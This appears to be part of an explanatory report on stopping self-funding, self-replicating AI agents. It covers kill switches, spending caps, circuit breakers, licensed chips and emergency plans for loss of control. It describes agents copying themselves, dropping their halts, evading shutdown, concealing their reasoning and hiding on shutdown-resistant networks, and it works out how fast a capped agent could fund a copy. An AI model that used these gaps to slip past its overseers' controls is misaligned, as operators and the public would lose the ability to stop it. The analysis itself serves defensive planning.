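A developer can build in a way to stop an agent without having to find it later. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one agent or a whole company account. Axios reports that it blocks the credentials the agent needs. The switch suits agents that work only through accounts their business controls, but not agents that have opened their own.

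Suzuki's agent has an economic halt. The system charges its account at every step, and the agent can't take another step once the balance reaches zero. Whoever runs its machine can also stop it at any time. Halts like these work only while each copy of the agent keeps them. An agent that rewrites its own code could remove one by mistake, and a person who wants an unstoppable agent would leave it out.

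Allen and colleagues propose limits outside the model. Caps on spending and on the number of transactions would restrict an agent before it did harm. A circuit breaker would suspend its permissions if it suddenly spent much faster than usual or departed from its declared behaviour, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices swing too far.

A daily spending cap could slow copying without stopping ordinary work. The agent in the earlier budget spends $27.73 a day, so a $50 cap would leave it about $22 a day to put towards a new copy. It would take nine days to spend the $202 needed for that copy, which is slower than the seven-day takedown rate. But a busy company might spend $50 in minutes and would need a higher limit, which a harmful agent might also obtain. Something also has to enforce the cap, such as a wallet company or a smart contract that holds the money.

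Reid and colleagues add that it's hard to choose the threshold at which a breaker trips. A halt across several platforms would also need cooperation that no standards body has yet organized, and the operator that triggered it might be liable for the interruption.

Another proposal is to build the halt into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Withdrawing the licence might stop an agent that rents sixteen chips to run its own model. But an agent that buys inference shares the provider's chips with thousands of customers, so withdrawing the licence for those chips would cut off the other customers too.

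### Plans for an emergency

Think tanks have begun to plan for AI systems that escape control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, calls for emergency protocols because failures of advanced AI could disrupt essential services. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels, starting with normal operation. Its warning signs include models that evade shutdown or conceal their reasoning. An agent that keeps running only because its owner forgot about it might show none of these signs.

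*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes matching the response to the cause. If control fails by accident, for example because many agents interact too fast for people to intervene, automatic circuit breakers should stop the agents. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, officials should escalate step by step, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. The plan covers only catastrophic incidents and leaves out detection, which is the hardest part of dealing with a small agent.

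Gruetzemacher's distinction between containing a system and eliminating the threat does apply here, because lifting containment too early returns everyone to where they started. If an issuer unfroze a shared wallet while one copy of the agent was still running, that copy could start paying for new ones.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals because they focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. For a self-funding agent, a useful plan would include tested contacts at hosts, model providers and issuers; an agreed standard of evidence; and a quick way to restore service to wrongly suspended customers.

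### Would central control be enough?

Qu and colleagues argue that centralized control "affects prevalence, not existence". Companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but not eliminate them, because the agents can spread across providers and countries and pay from their own wallets. Legal penalties won't deter every anonymous or malicious developer, and an agent can outlast a developer who loses interest. Qu and colleagues also argue that rare agents could still matter, since malware and botnets were rare at first too.

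*Personality Self-Replicators* is more optimistic about the near term. According to the essay, such agents will range from simple to very difficult to shut down. A typical host can turn off an agent that is visible on the open web, but an agent that uses an open-weight model on a distributed network built to resist shutdown would be among the hardest to stop. The essay predicts harm on the scale of computer viruses, which are costly but do not threaten civilization.

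One determined person with enough money could keep an agent running somewhere, and realistic controls can't rule that out. But most of the harm these agents are likely to do, such as spam and fraud, grows with their number, and suppliers can reduce that number by finding agents faster or making copies more expensive. A rare agent matters most if it can do great damage alone, and companies and courts would then have far more reason to hunt for it.

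Most of the agents described so far are relatively easy to cut off, because they depend on ordinary hosts, a few model providers and often a single stablecoin. That could change as small open-weight models improve, because more agents could then earn enough to rent a chip and do without a model provider.
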